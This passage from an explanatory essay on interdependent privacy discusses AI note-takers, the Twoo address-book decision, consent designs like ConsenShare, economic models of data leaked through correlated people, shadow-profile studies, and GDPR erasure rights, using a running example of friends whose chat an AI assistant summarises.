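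AI note-takers, programs that join a video call and transcribe it, have tested these laws. In August 2025 Justin Brewer, who had no account with the transcription company Otter.ai, filed a class action against it in a federal court in California. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, he alleged that the company had recorded him on a Zoom call without his permission and used such recordings to train its software. He also objected that Otter left its customers to get permission from everybody else on the call. Liu and colleagues found that doorbell makers' policies give customers much the same responsibility.

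An important question in such cases is whether the software is one participant's tool, like a tape recorder, or another listener. To decide, some California judges ask whether the software company used the conversation for its own purposes, while others ask only whether it could have. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a suit over software that listened in on customer-service calls, the judge took the second approach and let the claim go ahead because the plaintiffs alleged that Google was able to use callers' words to improve its models.

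The same test could help decide whether Ben's assistant is more like his notebook, which can't do anything with what he writes in it, or more like a stranger at the table. If the assistant's terms allow the company to train on his conversations, the company is another listener, and Ben's permission alone looks insufficient. His comparison with a notebook is much more plausible if the terms rule this out. However, a user can't easily tell from the screen which terms apply, and Ana can't tell at all.

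In April 2025, WhatsApp introduced a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy. When it is on, members of a chat cannot export the conversation, their phones do not automatically download its photos and videos, and they cannot use its messages for AI features within WhatsApp. A single member can turn it on for everyone in the chat. The setting works like an all-party rule, except that AI use is allowed until somebody objects. This takes far less effort than asking each member in advance. Ana could have turned the setting on before she mentioned Dan, but she would have had to think of it. Dan could not have turned it on because he is not a member of the chat.

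WhatsApp can enforce such a setting only inside its own app. Ben could still take a screenshot or copy out the text by hand, and a messaging company cannot easily control other software on the same device once a message has arrived. According to The Next Web, Apple has no obvious way to block the ChatGPT plugin short of changing how Macs grant access to the message database, which would also break a lot of legitimate software. The setting therefore works as a clear request that the app partly enforces. Among friends that may be most of what is needed, since Ben would at least know that Ana minds.

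### Each person for their own part

European regulators start with the people the data is about, including Dan. The clearest example is Twoo, a Belgian social network whose members could import their address books and invite the people in them. The Belgian Data Protection Authority fined the company 50,000 euros in its *Decision on the merits 25/2020* (14 May 2020).

To use the feature, a member chose an e-mail provider or a phone and gave permission on that provider's screen for Twoo to read the contacts. Twoo then copied all the contacts to its servers, including people who had never used the site. It showed the member a list of possible recipients and sent the invitations in the member's name. At first, every name on the list was already ticked. Twoo kept the contacts until the member stopped the synchronisation, or for up to three months after the account closed.

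Twoo argued that the member's consent covered all of this because an address book belongs primarily to the person who compiled it. It also warned that a stricter view would undermine online communication in general. Gmail, WhatsApp, phone operating systems and airline check-in pages all let people enter data about somebody else, and none of them asks that person first.

The authority rejected the argument about consent, holding that under the GDPR only the data subject can give valid consent, apart from parents acting for children and people with a legal mandate. It cited a 2013 Dutch investigation that had reached the same conclusion about WhatsApp users and the non-users in their address books. The exemption for purely private use could cover the member but not the company. In setting the fine, the authority conceded that it was debatable whether another legal basis might justify the invitations.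 It did not consider the question of consent debatable, because a company is supposed to know that its users cannot consent on behalf of third parties.

It then considered whether Twoo could rely on its legitimate interest in gaining members. It accepted that the interest was real, but found that storing everybody's details was more than necessary. It would allow only a procedure that regulators call "compare and forget". The company may briefly read the address book to see which contacts are already members, who have agreed to such use of their details, and it must delete the rest at once. The European Data Protection Board's *Summary Final Decision Art 60* (2021) describes the same limit and adds that it depends on proper technical safeguards.

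The authority gave a less satisfying answer to the comparison with Gmail and WhatsApp. It said that other companies were outside the scope of the case and that they too need a proper legal basis. But it also cited earlier guidance that contains a better answer. A service may hold other people's data that a user brings to it, as long as the data stays under the user's sole control and serves the user's private purposes. The service may not use the data for its own purposes, such as marketing to those people. Twoo's feature was partly a convenience for members and partly a way for Twoo to grow, and it failed this test because of the second purpose.

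The same reasoning applies to Ben's assistant. Notes that only Ben can see and that serve only him are like an address book in his e-mail account. If the company also uses them to train models or choose advertisements, it needs a justification that Ben cannot supply. A version of compare and forget would also suit an assistant well. It would read Ana's message for what Ben asked for, save the promise to repay him, and discard the remark about Dan without storing it. If the remark were a diagnosis, the stricter rule for health data would make this the prudent design in any case.

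Under the decision, Twoo could not have kept its feature by writing to the contacts to ask for their consent, because the authority held that such a message already uses their data and so needs prior consent. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called this a near-impossible situation for the platform, since the main purpose of an invitation is to reach people who have not joined. Twoo ended the feature, though members could still invite friends themselves through channels the friends already used.

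*Consensual and Privacy-Preserving Sharing of Multi-Subject and Interdependent Data*, a 2018 security conference paper by Olteanu, Huguenin and colleagues, describes ConsenShare, a prototype that avoids part of this difficulty by letting each person decide about their own face in a photo. One site hosts the photos, and a separate identity service holds data on what its registered users look like.

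Suppose Ana uploads a photo of Ben and Dan. Her device finds the faces and cuts them out. The identity service checks that no faces remain in the background and signs it, and the hosting site publishes this faceless version straight away. For each missing face, Ana's device calculates a list of numbers that describes it and sends the list, encrypted, through the hosting site to the identity service. The service looks for the closest match among its users and notifies that person, say Ben. He sees the background, his own face, who uploaded the photo and who will be able to view it, but not Dan's face. If he accepts, he releases a key, and the hosting site decrypts his face, checks that it is the one the identity service matched, and puts it back. A face stays out if the person refuses and, by default, if they never answer or have never registered.

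The last detail matters most for someone like Dan. ConsenShare treats silence as refusal, whereas most systems treat it as permission, as Twoo's did for everyone in an address book. Ana can still publish her photo at once, and each person's refusal affects only their own face, so the design avoids the veto that makes all-party rules awkward.

It can do this because each face occupies its own part of a picture. Other data is harder to divide. Olteanu and colleagues discuss genomes, which relatives partly share. Under the strictest rule they consider, a person could publish a genome only if every affected relative agreed, as in an all-party rule. Under a milder one, each relative would say how much of the data must be blurred, and the strictest demand would apply to all of it. Neither rule can include relatives who are not yet born.

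Ana's message contains both kinds of data. The diagnosis can be removed as cleanly as a face, but the promise to repay Ben cannot. An own-part rule therefore gives a clear answer about the diagnosis, but for the loan somebody must still decide whether one person's consent is enough or both must agree.

### The cost of asking

Asking everyone for consent gives information away, even though it sounds like the most respectful policy. If Ben's assistant asked Dan for permission to store the fact that Dan has epilepsy, it would need his address and would have to work out which Dan Ana meant, which is more data about him than the summary contained. If it picked the wrong Dan, it would tell a stranger about a medical condition. Dan would also learn that Ana had talked about him. He has a fair claim to know that, but an automated message is a bad way to find out.

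Olteanu and colleagues point out that answers to consent requests also reveal information. If Ben regularly agrees to appear in Ana's photos, whoever handles the requests can conclude that they are close. Their design therefore splits the work between two companies. The hosting site passes on requests without knowing whom they concern, and the identity service receives faces as numbers without knowing which ones belong to the same photo. If the two companies cooperated, or were the same company, they could link people to photos even before anyone had agreed, although the faces would remain encrypted.

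This protection requires people to register pictures of their faces with the identity service before they can be asked for consent, so somebody who wants to stay out of other people's photos must first hand over photos of themselves. In a 2017 survey of 321 Facebook users, Olteanu and colleagues found that only 38.9% were comfortable or very comfortable with registering, although 53.6% said they would use the system. The respondents came from Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks, where people are probably more at ease with technology than most, and they judged the system from a description and could not try it.

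Standing instructions would cut the number of questions. In the same survey, 92.5% said they would set a rule to refuse explicit photos automatically. Dan could tell a service once that nobody may store anything about his health. He would have to keep the rule broad, because an instruction to refuse anything that mentions epilepsy would itself disclose the condition.

For photos, at least, asking everyone shown for consent would usually involve few people. Of the 17,257 Flickr photos on which Olteanu and colleagues tested their prototype, 61.2% had no faces and only 18.8% had more than one. A few showed too many people to ask, including one with 230 faces. Messages are probably harder, since friends talk about absent people all the time, and an assistant that sent each of them a request would soon become unbearable.

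Asking only one person avoids all this, but the harms are easy to overlook because they fall on people who don't know about them. In the survey, 41.1% of respondents said they do not tag or link friends in the photos they post, so those friends may never find out. About one respondent in ten reported discrimination or prejudice because of something online about them, and two thirds of these said that others had shared it. That is roughly 22 people, too few to estimate how common the problem is but enough to show that it occurs. Liu and colleagues observe that even when a regulator or court steps in, the remedies almost always go to a device's users and not to the bystanders it recorded.

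A holder can leave out the data of people who have not agreed, without having to ask them. ConsenShare's blank faces work this way, as does compare and forget, and neither discloses anything to anyone. The assistant could store the loan with Ben's permission and leave out the diagnosis without contacting Dan. It would need to ask somebody only if it had a real use for data that it could not separate. For the loan, that would be Ana, who is already in the chat and knows everything the question would reveal.

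Leaving data out has drawbacks too. An assistant that discards everything about absent people would be less useful for ordinary kindness, such as remembering that a friend's child can't eat nuts. Ben could add such a note himself, and he would at least have decided to. Olteanu and colleagues also see a conflict with free speech. For example, waiting for consent to publish pictures of a mass protest would suppress the news. They suggest publishing such photos at once with the faces blurred. Blurring preserves most of what matters about a crowd, but it would ruin a photo meant to show that a particular official was there. They would exempt public figures for this reason, so the system, or whoever runs it, has to decide who counts as one.

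The approach also depends on noticing other people in the data. ConsenShare blanks out faces it detects but cannot identify. If it misses a face, the face stays in the picture and ConsenShare never asks that person for consent. Finding people in text is harder, because a message can mention someone without naming them, as in "my brother". If the assistant misses Dan in Ana's sentence, it will store his diagnosis with only Ben's permission.

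## What other people's data reveals after one person refuses or deletes

Even if Ben's assistant notices Dan, leaves out the diagnosis, and deletes whatever Ana asks it to, the company behind it may still hold data that Ana's friends and relatives gave about themselves with valid consent. The company could use that data to guess things Ana refused to share or has since deleted. How much a deletion achieves depends partly on how accurate those guesses are.

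### Measuring the leak

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022), an economic model of data markets, measures what other people's data reveals about a person as "leaked information". An observer guesses a number that describes the person, such as how careful they are with money. Leaked information is the amount by which data lowers the mean squared error of that guess, which is the average squared gap between the guess and the truth.

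Take Ana and Dan, and score their carefulness so that the average person gets 0 and the variance (the average squared distance from 0) is 1. With no data, the company's best guess is 0 and its mean squared error is 1. A leak of 0 then means that it has learned nothing, and a leak of 1 that it knows the trait exactly. Each sibling's data, perhaps a purchase history, shows the trait plus random noise, which also has a variance of 1. Their traits have a correlation of r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical, and everything follows a bell curve. The leak about Ana depends on who shares:

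- **Only Ana.** Half the variance in her data comes from the trait and half from noise, so the best guess is half of whatever number the data shows. The error is then half the difference between trait and noise, and its variance is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. The leak is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.
- **Only Dan.** By the same reasoning, his data takes 1/2 off the error about him. Ana's trait is r times Dan's plus a part that has nothing to do with him, so any gain in accuracy about Dan counts r² as much for Ana once squared. The leak about her is r²/2, or 0.32 when r is 0.8.
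- **Both.** Dan's data leaves an error about Ana of V = 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. A noisy reading of her own trait lowers an error of V to V/(V + 1), which is a fall of V²/(V + 1). Here that is 0.4624/1.68 = 0.275, so the total leak is 0.32 + 0.275 = 0.595. For any r, the sum simplifies to 2/(4 − r²).

If Ana deletes her data and Dan keeps his, the leak about her drops from 0.595 to 0.32. About 54% of what the company could work out about her is still there. The result is very sensitive to r:

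| Correlation r | Leak about Ana from Dan's data alone | Leak when both share | Share left after Ana deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.505 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.533 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.595 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 75% |

Even when the traits are identical, deleting Ana's data removes a quarter of the leak, because her data was a second noisy measurement of the same trait. At the other end of the table, deletion works nearly as well as people imagine. Dan's epilepsy probably belongs there. A bell curve fits a yes-or-no fact badly, but his friends' purchases and posts can hardly predict his epilepsy, so deleting the sentence that states it removes almost everything the company knew about it.

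However, weak correlations add up. If k people share their data, and each has a correlation of r with Ana and with each other, the leak about her is kr²/(2 − r + kr). Ten people with r = 0.5 leak 0.385, about three times as much as one of them would. Adding more people with r = 0.5 never raises the leak above 0.5, which is what Ana's own data would leak by itself.

### Why the price falls below the harm

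An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone who had no say in the deal. De Brouwer (2020), in *Privacy self-management and the issue of privacy externalities*, applies the term to services that users get partly in exchange for other people's data. In De Brouwer's account, interdependent privacy is a fact about the world, while the externality depends partly on choices, such as a company's default settings, and on who profits from them.

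We can use the leak figures to see how an externality distorts the price of data. Suppose the company earns 100 euros for each unit of leaked information, while Ana and Dan would each pay 200 euros to prevent a unit of leak about themselves. They value their privacy more than the company values their data, so no sale should take place. If their data were uncorrelated, no sale would take place, because the company would have to pay Ana 200 × 0.5 = 100 euros for information worth 50 euros to it.

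With r at 0.8, the sale goes ahead. If Dan is selling, Ana has already lost 0.32, and selling her own data adds only 0.275 to her loss. The company can therefore buy her data for 200 × 0.275 = 55 euros, and Dan's for the same price by the same logic. It earns about 119 euros from the two of them, pays out 110 and keeps 9. Each sibling suffers 119 euros of harm and receives 55, a net loss of 64. Ana would also lose 200 × 0.32 = 64 euros if she refused while Dan sold, so refusing gains her nothing. The low price she accepts therefore doesn't show that she doesn't care about her privacy.

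Acemoglu and colleagues show that when r, the correlation between two people's data, is above roughly 0.85, the company pays less for both people's data together than it would for one person's. They count free services as part of the price, so the argument also covers companies that never pay cash.

This result depends heavily on the model's assumption that the company can steer people towards the outcome it prefers. Without that assumption, Ana and Dan would both refuse 55 euros if each expected the other to refuse, and neither would lose anything. The assumption is plausible for millions of strangers, who can't coordinate, but much less so for a brother and sister. Biczók and Chia's game about Facebook apps was harsher in this respect, since a user benefited from installing the app whatever their friend did.

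Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, model an intermediary that buys data from consumers and resells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. The intermediary has to compensate each consumer only for the effect of her own disclosure on her, not for its effect on others or the effect of their disclosures on her. As the number of consumers grows, each one adds less to what the producer can learn, so the gap between the value of the data and its price widens. Bergemann and colleagues offer this as an explanation of the "privacy paradox", in which people say they value privacy but give up their data for very little. *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition* (2021) also concludes that correlation lets platforms buy data more cheaply, whatever share of people take part.

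Removing names from data doesn't stop it from affecting people who refused to share theirs. When consumers look alike before any data is collected, the intermediary in Bergemann and colleagues' model prefers to collect the data anonymously, and the producer then sets one price for the whole market. Buyers avoid personal prices, but someone who never shared anything still pays a price based on everyone else's data.

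Externalities can also benefit people. A driver whose phone reports a traffic jam helps the drivers behind, and Bergemann and colleagues include such benefits. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, works out who gains and who loses when a firm passes on a customer's record. If some customers would pay 3 for an insurance policy and the rest only 1, the insurer does better charging 3 whenever it thinks the chance that a customer would pay 3 is above one third. Somebody else's record might raise its estimate for Ana from 30% to 36%, so that her price rises from 1 to 3, or lower it from 36% to 30%, so that her price falls from 3 to 1. Her price changes even though she never dealt with the firm that disclosed the record.

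Sun compares a ban on disclosure, no rule at all, and a right for each customer to veto the use of other people's records in setting her price. The veto does best, because customers use it only when the record would harm them. It is attractive because it gives Ana control over what a company does to her without giving her control over Dan's data. But she would have to know that his record had affected her price, and insurers do not normally disclose that. The problem also disappears under perfect competition, where sellers have no power to charge more.

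Acemoglu and colleagues found that competition between platforms for users does not fix the underpricing and may make it worse. Under some conditions, shutting down the data market would leave people better off overall. Taxes tailored to each person would work in theory but are impractical. Acemoglu and colleagues instead propose "decorrelation", in which an intermediary transforms a person's data before a platform receives it, so that it still describes that person but no longer helps predict anyone else. This is roughly the reverse of anonymisation, which hides the person who shares. However, the intermediary has to know how people's data is related, and information about who resembles whom is itself sensitive.

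### Guessing about people who never joined or who left

The models show what correlation would do, but not how strong it is among real people. Some of the best evidence of its strength comes from research on shadow profiles of people without an account. *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2012) found that members' friendships and e-mail contacts were enough to predict many of the ties between non-members.

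Predictions about non-users are hard to check because researchers rarely know the correct answers. In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (2017), the computational social scientist David Garcia avoided this problem by using the archive of Friendster, a social network that closed in 2015. Friendster numbered accounts in the order people joined, so Garcia could treat later members as non-users at an earlier date and check predictions about them against the profiles they eventually created. He used the first 20 million accounts, about 3 million of which had public information, to predict the sexual orientation and relationship status of people who had not yet joined. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more users shared their contact lists, and each factor strengthened the effect of the other.

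In an earlier Friendster study, *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014) hid some users' sexual orientation and trained a program to recover it from their friends' profiles. When the program labelled someone a homosexual woman, it was right up to 60% of the time, but it found only 2% to 4% of the women in that group, so most were safe from identification by this method. However, at least four in ten of the people it gave this label were mislabelled, and they could hardly correct a label they didn't know about.

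Friendster's archive did not record who had shared a contact list, so the researchers had to make assumptions. In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) had better evidence, because each tweet showed whether it came from the phone app, which they took as a sign that the user had shared contacts. They sampled 1,017 users and collected 68,447 of their contacts. To guess where a person lived before joining, they picked the most common city among contacts who were already on Twitter and used the app. The median error was 68.7 km, and the guess was the right city 32% of the time. Guesses from randomly chosen users had a median error of 6,309 km. That is a weak comparison, since anyone who guessed the right country would beat it, but 32% is still high for one simple rule.

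These studies tested what a platform could do. Garcia cautions in Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* that they don't prove platforms build such profiles of non-users.

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, collected about 30.9 million public posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most. They estimated predictability, the chance that an ideal algorithm would correctly guess the next word a person writes. Predictability was about 53% using a user's own past posts, and the past posts of eight or nine contacts alone did as well. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of contacts, they got 60.8% from contacts alone and 64.0% with the user's own posts added. A platform could thus keep about 95% of its predictive accuracy after the person deleted their account.

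The widely cited 95% figure overstates how much contacts' posts reveal about a person. Much of what people write is predictable because they share a language and discuss the same news. Bagrow and colleagues tested this by replacing the real contacts with strangers, or with random posts written at the same times, and predictability still reached 51.2%. Above that baseline, the real contacts supply 9.6 of a possible 12.8 points, so about 75% of the predictability specific to that person survives deletion. These figures are also upper limits for an ideal algorithm predicting words, which is different from inferring a diagnosis. After someone leaves, their friends stop replying to them and the data slowly goes out of date. Even so, 75% is far more than most people who close an account would expect.

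Language models have made this sort of guessing much easier. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) describes PRIVA-SEE, a system that uses one to draw conclusions about study participants. Medical conditions made up 8.5% of the inferences and mental health conditions 2.6%. One inference that a participant rated as accurate began "You or someone close to you has experienced trauma", without specifying which. If the system drew the same kind of conclusion from Ana's phone, the "someone close" could be Dan, and only Ana would get the chance to object.

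### Relatives' DNA

Genetic data is the clearest case of correlation because the strength of the correlation is known in advance and, unlike a friendship, doesn't fade. Full siblings, such as Ana and her brother Dan, share on average about half of the DNA that varies between people. For a trait that depends only on many genes with small, additive effects, their correlation is about 0.5, so the second row of the table applies. If Ana asked a testing company to delete her sample while Dan's stayed on file, about 23% of the leak about her would remain. Most traits also depend on upbringing and luck, which lowers the figure.

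Some diseases appear only in people who inherit a faulty copy of a gene from each parent. If one person tests positive for such a disease, both parents almost certainly carry a faulty copy, even if neither has been tested.

De Brouwer points out that a customer who sends off a DNA testing kit discloses part of the whole family's data. Testing companies also make money by reusing the data for medical research and profiling, and by offering their services to the police. The relatives are not parties to the customer's contract with the company.

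### Whether correlation gives anyone a claim

A defender of the companies can reply that inferring something about a person is different from disclosing it. Dan's purchase history is about Dan. If it helps somebody guess how Ana handles money, nobody has revealed anything she told them, and she has no right to have it deleted. Munch and Mainz, who think that sharing facts about oneself rarely wrongs anyone else, would mostly agree, though they make an exception for genetic information.

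Some technical work on anonymised data rests on a similar idea. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) starts from the position that a dataset cannot compromise the privacy of people who are not in it. Measures of this kind first estimate how well an attacker could guess a fact about a person from everybody else's records, then count only the improvement on that baseline as a loss of privacy. In the example, Dan's data sets the baseline of 0.32, and Ana's own record adds 0.275. On this view, deleting her record reverses her entire loss of privacy. The paper concedes that its position strictly holds only if people in the data are independent of people outside it. If a member called Mary and a non-member called Nate have identical data, the baseline already reveals Nate's data. The paper recommends removing such dependent records before computing the baseline, and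 notes that they are common in banks' data on joint accounts.

A person's right to refuse or delete can't reasonably cover everything that other people's data reveals about them. Suppose ten thousand people let a hospital study their records, and the study finds that a common sleeping pill makes seizures more likely. Anyone who knows that Dan takes the pill can now infer that he has a higher risk of seizures, even though his records weren't among them. He can't reasonably ask ten thousand people to withdraw their records for that reason. If the right covered every such correlation, almost everyone could veto the use of almost everyone else's data, which is one reason Viljoen wants collective rules for it.

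But the reply doesn't justify everything a company does with a correlation. To build a shadow profile of Dan, a platform needs to know who his friends are, which it learns from contact lists containing his name and number. Those entries are data about him, even if his friends uploaded them innocently. If the platform discarded them, as the Belgian regulator required of Twoo, it would still have his friends' own data but could not tell that they were his friends. Garcia's result fits this, since the predictions improved as more people shared their lists.

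If the company stores a note that Dan probably has epilepsy, that note is a new record about Dan, separate from the data behind it. Deleting it takes nothing away from Ana or anyone else. But the company can make the same guess again from the same data, much as a database can sometimes recompute a deleted value from the remaining rows. Dan therefore needs the company to delete the note and to stop guessing about him, and it can only stop if it keeps enough information to recognise him.

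## What the law does with an erasure request

In the European Union, Dan can ask the company behind Ben's assistant to delete the note about his epilepsy under Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure or "right to be forgotten". Ana can make the same request about the loan. Whether they succeed depends on whether the GDPR binds the holder, whether one of six grounds for erasure applies, and whether one of five exceptions lets the holder keep the data. Article 17 covers only the requester and the controller, so Ben and Chloe have no formal part in the procedure.

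### Which holders must answer

Two CJEU rulings limit the GDPR's exemption for household activity. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, built web pages at home about herself and 18 colleagues, and mentioned that one had hurt her foot and was working half-time. In *Lindqvist* (2003) the court held that the exemption does not cover pages that anyone on the internet can read, and that the foot injury was health data. František Ryneš, whose windows somebody kept breaking, fixed a camera to his house that also filmed the footpath and the door opposite. A suspect it recorded challenged the recording. In *Ryneš* (2014) the court held that filming public space from a private house is not a purely household activity, but that his wish to protect his family and property could count as a legitimate interest.

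Neither limit affects a private chat between three friends, and the GDPR's preamble gives correspondence as an example of household activity, so Article 17 does not apply to the copies on Ben's and Chloe's phones. It would apply to a copy that Ben had posted on an open web page. A chat with two hundred members, many of them strangers to each other, falls between these cases, and the two judgments do not settle whether Article 17 applies.

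The companies whose products Ben uses cannot claim the exemption, but they might argue, as Ring does, that they are only processors. If the assistant's company stored notes only on Ben's behalf, and Ben is exempt, nobody would have to answer Dan. But companies that sell AI assistants to consumers generally call themselves controllers in their European privacy policies, and a company that also uses the notes for its own purposes, such as training, is almost certainly one.

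A controller normally has a month to respond, plus two more for complicated requests. The note is in Ben's account, so Dan must tell the company whose account to search. Dan's identity card proves his name but not that he is the brother Ana meant. If the company confirms that it has deleted a note about his epilepsy, it reveals what Ben's assistant stored, and an impostor could get the same information by making the same request. It would be safer for the company to reply that it has deleted anything of that kind it may have held.

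Dan also needs to know that a company holds his data before he can ask it to erase them. Article 14 requires a controller that obtains someone's data from another source to inform that person, usually within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A company with millions of users would surely rely on that exception.

### The grounds for Ana's and Dan's requests

A request needs only one of the six grounds in Article 17. For Ana and Dan, they work out roughly as follows:

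| Ground for erasure | Ana and the loan | Dan and the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The controller no longer needs the data | Yes, once nobody can dispute the loan | Probably, since Ben's assistant never needed it |
| The person withdraws consent and no other legal basis exists | No, she never gave the company consent | No, for the same reason |
| The person objects and no overriding reason exists | Her main ground | Available |
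| The processing was unlawful | Only if the company had no legitimate interest at the start | His main ground |
| Another law requires erasure | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| An online service collected the data from a child with consent | No | No |

Dan has the easier case. The company needs an exception to the ban on processing health data, and none seems to fit. Dan has not given explicit consent, and Ben cannot give it for him, as the Belgian regulator held in the Twoo case.

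The company may reply that it cannot inspect every sentence its users save. The CJEU has dealt with two versions of that argument. In *GC and Others* (2019), four people wanted Google to remove links to pages with sensitive information about them. The court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine, but only once someone's request leads it to check. In *Russmedia* (2025), it was stricter with a Romanian marketplace site on which an unknown person had posted an advertisement falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services. The site had to identify advertisements with sensitive data before publishing them and check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. Only Ben sees the private notes, so the stricter duty may not extend to them. But even under the milder rule, the company can't claim ignorance once Dan has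 written to it.

Ana's request is harder, because the company can probably justify storing the loan sentence by legitimate interest. She can object under Article 21 and give reasons specific to her situation, such as not wanting a technology company to know about her debts. The company must then stop using the data unless it demonstrates "compelling legitimate grounds" that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. The interest that justified storing the sentence may not be compelling enough to justify keeping it. If the company used the note to advertise loans to her, she would not need a reason, because an objection to direct marketing always succeeds.

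The passage of time also helps Ana's case. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a German credit agency had copied records from a public insolvency register showing that people had been released from their debts. The register deleted these records after six months, but the agency kept them for three years. The court held that the agency could not keep them longer than the register did. Ana can similarly argue that a company should not keep a record of a debt between friends after she has paid it.

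### Where Ben and Chloe come in

Under Article 17, the controller can refuse an erasure request to the extent that it needs the data for one of five purposes. Three of these have little to do with a group chat: legal duties and official tasks, public health, and archiving or research. The other two are freedom of expression and information, and the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims.

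None of these is a general exception for other people's interests. Articles 15 and 20, which let people obtain copies of their data and move it to another service, do include such a clause, under which exercising the right must not "adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others". Article 17 may lack one because deleting a thread, unlike giving Ana a copy of it, doesn't disclose other people's data. But deletion can still harm others by destroying something they may need. Ben and Chloe therefore have to rely on the weighing of interests that follows an objection, on freedom of expression, or on legal claims.

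Ben's best argument is the exception for legal claims. Article 17 does not specify whose claim it must be, so his should count even though the company has to invoke the exception. The exception would last until Ana repaid him or it was too late to sue. The general time limit is three years in Germany, counted from the end of the year, and five in France. However, the company must show that it needs the note for the claim, and Ben still has Ana's original message on his phone. Article 17 does not apply to that message because of the household exemption, which therefore protects him better than any of the exceptions. He would need the assistant's copy only if he lost the original, and a summary written by software is poor evidence.

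Chloe has no legal claim, and her wish to reread an old conversation is very different from what the courts have weighed as freedom of expression and information, such as journalism or the public's interest in search results. That leaves legitimate interest, but once Ana objects, the reason for keeping the data has to be compelling, and Chloe's probably isn't. Chloe too has a copy on her own phone. If the only copy were on a company's server, she could lose it and have no ground in Article 17 to stop the deletion.

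Ben also cannot control whether the company weighs his interests. It does so only if Ana's request rests on an objection. If it had relied on her consent and had no other legal basis, her withdrawal would leave only the five exceptions as grounds for refusing. Article 17 does not require the company to hear Ben, or even to warn him, before it deletes. The company has to represent his interests itself and has little reason to do it well, because wrongly refusing Ana can bring a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while Ben will rarely sue over a lost note.

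There are two replies to this. First, the GDPR's preamble describes data protection as a right that courts must balance against other fundamental rights, so a court could consider Ben's interests whichever ground Ana used. Second, a general clause about other people's rights would give controllers an excuse to refuse almost any request, since so much personal data involves somebody else. The second reply is serious. A duty to ask Ben's view before deleting the loan sentence would solve most of the problem without creating a new exception, at least where he already has an account with the company.

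### During and after the dispute

As a middle course, Article 18 lets Ana demand, as soon as she objects, that the company restrict its use of the note until it has decided whose interests prevail. The company could do this by moving the note to a separate system or hiding it from users. During the restriction, it may still use the note with Ana's consent, for legal claims, for an important public interest, or to protect another person's rights. Article 17 has no equivalent of that last exception.

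Ben can also use Article 18, because the loan sentence is about him too. If the company no longer needs the note but he needs it for a legal claim, he can ask for restriction instead of deletion. The article does not settle which request prevails if Ana demands erasure the same day. Even Dan might prefer temporary restriction if he wanted to prove that the company had stored his diagnosis unlawfully.

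After deleting the data, the company must notify everyone it shared the data with, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Article 19 entitles Ana and Dan to learn who those recipients were. If the assistant had copied the summary into a calendar service, the company would have to notify that service. Ben may well count as a recipient too, but the notice would reach him after the deletion, and because he is exempt, he would not have to delete anything.

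Passing the message on matters because deleted data can return. In *Proximus* (2022), a man had his number removed from a Belgian telephone directory, and a routine update from his telephone company put it back. The CJEU held that the directory's publisher had to pass his withdrawal of consent on to the company that had supplied the number and to the other directories the publisher had supplied. The same could happen in Ben's account if the assistant reread the old thread and wrote a new note about Dan.

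### How controllers handle requests

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, has checked how well organisations handle erasure requests. For its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), adopted on 10 February 2026, 32 authorities used a common questionnaire, which 764 controllers answered. The authorities rated overall compliance as "average". Many controllers struggled with the parts of Article 17 that matter most for shared records. They balanced competing rights unevenly, and some applied the exceptions without looking at the individual case. One treated personal data in emails, which are among the most common shared records, as outside the scope of the right. That controller would refuse erasure to everyone who appears in its correspondence.

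The Board also found that some controllers answered requests by anonymising data with methods that did not work. This mistake is easy to make with shared records. If the company replaced "Dan" with "Ana's brother", anyone who knew the family would still know whose epilepsy it was. Other controllers had trouble deleting data from back-ups or deciding how long to keep it. The Board recommends that legal or compliance staff take part in any decision to refuse or postpone a request, and suggests that regulators publish clearer guidance on the exceptions.

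The actual situation may be worse than the review found. Each authority chose whom to contact, and most were gathering facts, while only nine conducted formal investigations. The Bulgarian and Polish authorities each wrote to thousands of controllers, so most of those contacted evidently never replied, and those that did are probably better organised. The review also provides little evidence about the opposite mistake, deleting a record that someone else needed, because it examined whether controllers honour requests, not how doing so affects third parties.

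### The baptismal register in Ghent

The CJEU now has to decide a case about a record that names several people. A man the court calls JM was baptised as a baby in Ghent in June 1955. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase*, he wrote to the Catholic diocese in March 2021 and asked it to delete every reference to him from its registers and archives. The diocese drew two diagonal lines across his entry and noted that he had left the Church, but the data underneath was still legible. JM complained to the Belgian regulator, which in December 2023 gave the diocese 30 days to erase the data. The diocese appealed, and the Brussels Court of Appeal sent the CJEU five questions.

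One of the questions in *Case C-12/25, Bisdom Gent* (2025), printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, is whether it matters that the register is a bound book with other people's details on the back of the page. Another is whether a note in the margin is enough. Each entry also names the minister, the parents and the godparents. According to the Catholic news site The Pillar, COMECE, the commission of the EU's Catholic bishops' conferences, argues that each of them has an independent interest in an intact record of their part in the ceremony. This is essentially Chloe's argument for a complete thread.

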